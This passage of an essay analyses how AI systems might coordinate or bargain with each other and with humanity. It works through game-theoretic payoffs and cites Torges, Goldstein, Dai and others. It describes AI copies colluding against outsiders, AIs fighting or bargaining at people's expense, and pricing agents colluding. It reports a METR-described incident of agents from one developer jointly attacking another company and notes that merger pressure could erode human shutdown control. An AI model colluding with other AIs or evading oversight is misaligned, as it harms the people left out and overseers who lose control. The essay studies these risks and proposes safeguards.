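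Copies of one model might be able to predict each other's conduct well while remaining opaque to other AIs. Gauthier's model of conditional cooperation gives a rough idea of what would happen. Suppose copies make up 20% of a population and always recognise each other. They cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, while outsiders always defect. With the payoffs used earlier, a copy gets 2/3 when it meets another copy and 1/3 when it meets an outsider, so it averages 0.40. An outsider always gets 1/3.

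The copies do better at any group size, so others have a reason to adopt the same model or to impersonate it. An outsider that could pass as a copy would exploit the real copies and average about 0.47. So the group would have to check its members carefully, and outsiders would have little reason to trust it.

Torges gives another reason to expect trouble between groups. An AI usually bargains well with counterparties that resemble those it met in training, and AIs from different developers may have met very different ones. He compares this to cultural differences in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students usually ranged from 42% to 48%, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Someone used to offering 25% could easily fail to reach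 a deal with someone used to 45%. However, Torges considers the evidence for such losses weak, since distrust of strangers could also explain any drop in cooperation between people from different cultures.

A shared developer does not guarantee trust either. Torges notes that two systems with the same training procedure can learn incompatible bargaining rules because of random differences at the start. Even exact copies can have secret instructions from different principals. In Liang and Xu's experiments, copies did only slightly better with each other than with different models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many agents from one developer had acted together in an attack on another company. The agents had exchanged messages, so the incident does not show that copies can read each other without communicating.

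### If AIs can read each other but people can't

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AIs that are roughly as powerful as humanity and whose goals conflict with ours. He argues that the two sides could easily disagree about who would win a war. If both were optimistic enough, no settlement would satisfy both, as in Fearon's example of two states that are each certain of winning.

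Goldstein gives several reasons why the odds of winning a war between AIs and people would be hard to estimate. Nobody can convert an AI's test score into a chance of military victory, and there have been no such wars to learn from. Biological weapons might not affect AIs, which could also make decisions far faster than people. He grants that this uncertainty doesn't have to produce disagreement, since both sides could be equally unsure, but he expects AIs and people to analyse evidence differently. He also thinks many people would see AIs as obedient tools, assume that victory was certain, and never consider a bargain.

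Knowing each other's strength would not be enough to prevent war if AIs were growing stronger. Suppose people have a 90% chance of winning a war this year but only 10% next year, and a war now would settle who gets the disputed resources in both years. If the resources are worth 1 each year and war would destroy 20% of them, war now is worth 1.44 to people. The AIs could offer people everything this year, but next year people could count on only 0.08, the value of fighting then. The total of 1.08 is less than 1.44, so people do better by attacking now.

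If the AIs could bind themselves to give people 0.60 next year, peace would be worth 1.60 to people and 0.40 to the AIs, who could expect only 0.16 from war. People would accept only if they could verify that commitment. Two AIs that could read each other might be able to make such an agreement with each other but not with people.

The AIs could also bargain at people's expense. Suppose two AIs and humanity each hold a third of some resource, and any two could take the other's share by force. The AIs can bind themselves to take half each. People might offer one of them 60% to change sides, but the AI couldn't verify that people would keep the promise. People would be left out because they and the AIs can't read each other. A proof-based program would likewise defect against a person, since it can't prove that the person will cooperate.

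Shared laws may not protect people if AIs can merge. Hanson compares planning for a future with far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. He argues that people would have few useful skills to offer, so they should want neighbours who respect property. They could live well if the robots used the same law with people as among themselves. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. This objection is weaker if AIs can read each other only within groups, because separate groups would still need rules for dealing with each other, and people might be able to rely on the same rules.

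Dai also warns that human control could prevent an AI from joining such a merger. Seemingly, an AI that lets people switch it off or change it couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a competitive advantage, developers would be under pressure to give up that control.

Legibility can also help agents collude. When the pricing agents of two rival shops cooperate, they keep prices high at their customers' expense. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* acknowledges that coordination tools could serve harmful plots, but expects faster development of some of these tools to be beneficial on balance, partly because they would help the rest of society coordinate against such harms. But if only AIs can use these tools to verify each other's commitments, people don't get that protection.

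### What developers could do

Torges doubts that developers can safely leave these problems to future AIs. Any rule for choosing a fair division will favor one AI, so the AIs would have to bargain over the rule, then over how to choose the rule, and so on. Developers today don't know which rule would favor their own system, so their choice is more like deciding which side of the road to drive on, where agreeing matters more than which side is chosen. He also quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who argued that negotiators who don't know the best terms they could get are more likely to look for joint gains and less likely to reach a deadlock by holding out.

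Developers could make their systems compatible by using similar training environments, giving the people who train them common instructions, or agreeing on a procedure for high-stakes negotiations. They could also build one joint system. Torges prefers a joint system because it leaves no separate AIs to bargain with each other and would be harder for a developer to abandon. But he thinks compatible systems would be easier to arrange. Once two systems work well together, neither developer gains by changing its own, whereas a joint system needs a permanent organisation to run it. Technical standards are also common, while he knows of no case in which separate actors merged to solve a coordination problem.

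Either arrangement could still be bad for people outside it. Compatible AIs might collude more easily, and a joint system would give its developers a great deal of power.

The Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on commitments that AIs or their developers might make too early. It plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and asks developers to keep those alternatives open where doing so has little downside. Suppose a developer forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war left nobody alive to approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests a narrow exception for this case.

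A ban on all early commitments could do harm, because surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. A developer that restricts early commitments alone may put its own AI at a disadvantage, since an AI that waits to commit may have to give in to one that has already committed. Rules on commitments would therefore work better if the leading developers adopted them together.

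Developers could also choose what their agents may learn about each other. An agent could use an enclave or DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure to show that it keeps agreements while hiding its price limit. This would protect it from exploitation, but the agents would still miss some mutually beneficial deals, because Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can secure all such deals when price limits are hidden.

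To keep people from being left out, developers could require that human overseers be able to check any commitment the agents can check. Overseers would then at least know about a bargain between AIs, unless the agents had another way to verify each other. Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities more carefully and designing AIs to analyse information as people do, so that both sides reach similar estimates of their strength. He also proposes limiting how fast capabilities grow and giving AIs a place in democratic institutions.

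These measures depend on transparency to different degrees. Developers can train AIs to bargain compatibly even if the AIs remain opaque to each other. Rules on early commitments matter most once AIs can make commitments that others believe. Rules on disclosure work only if an agent can prove the facts it reveals and can't be forced to reveal the rest.
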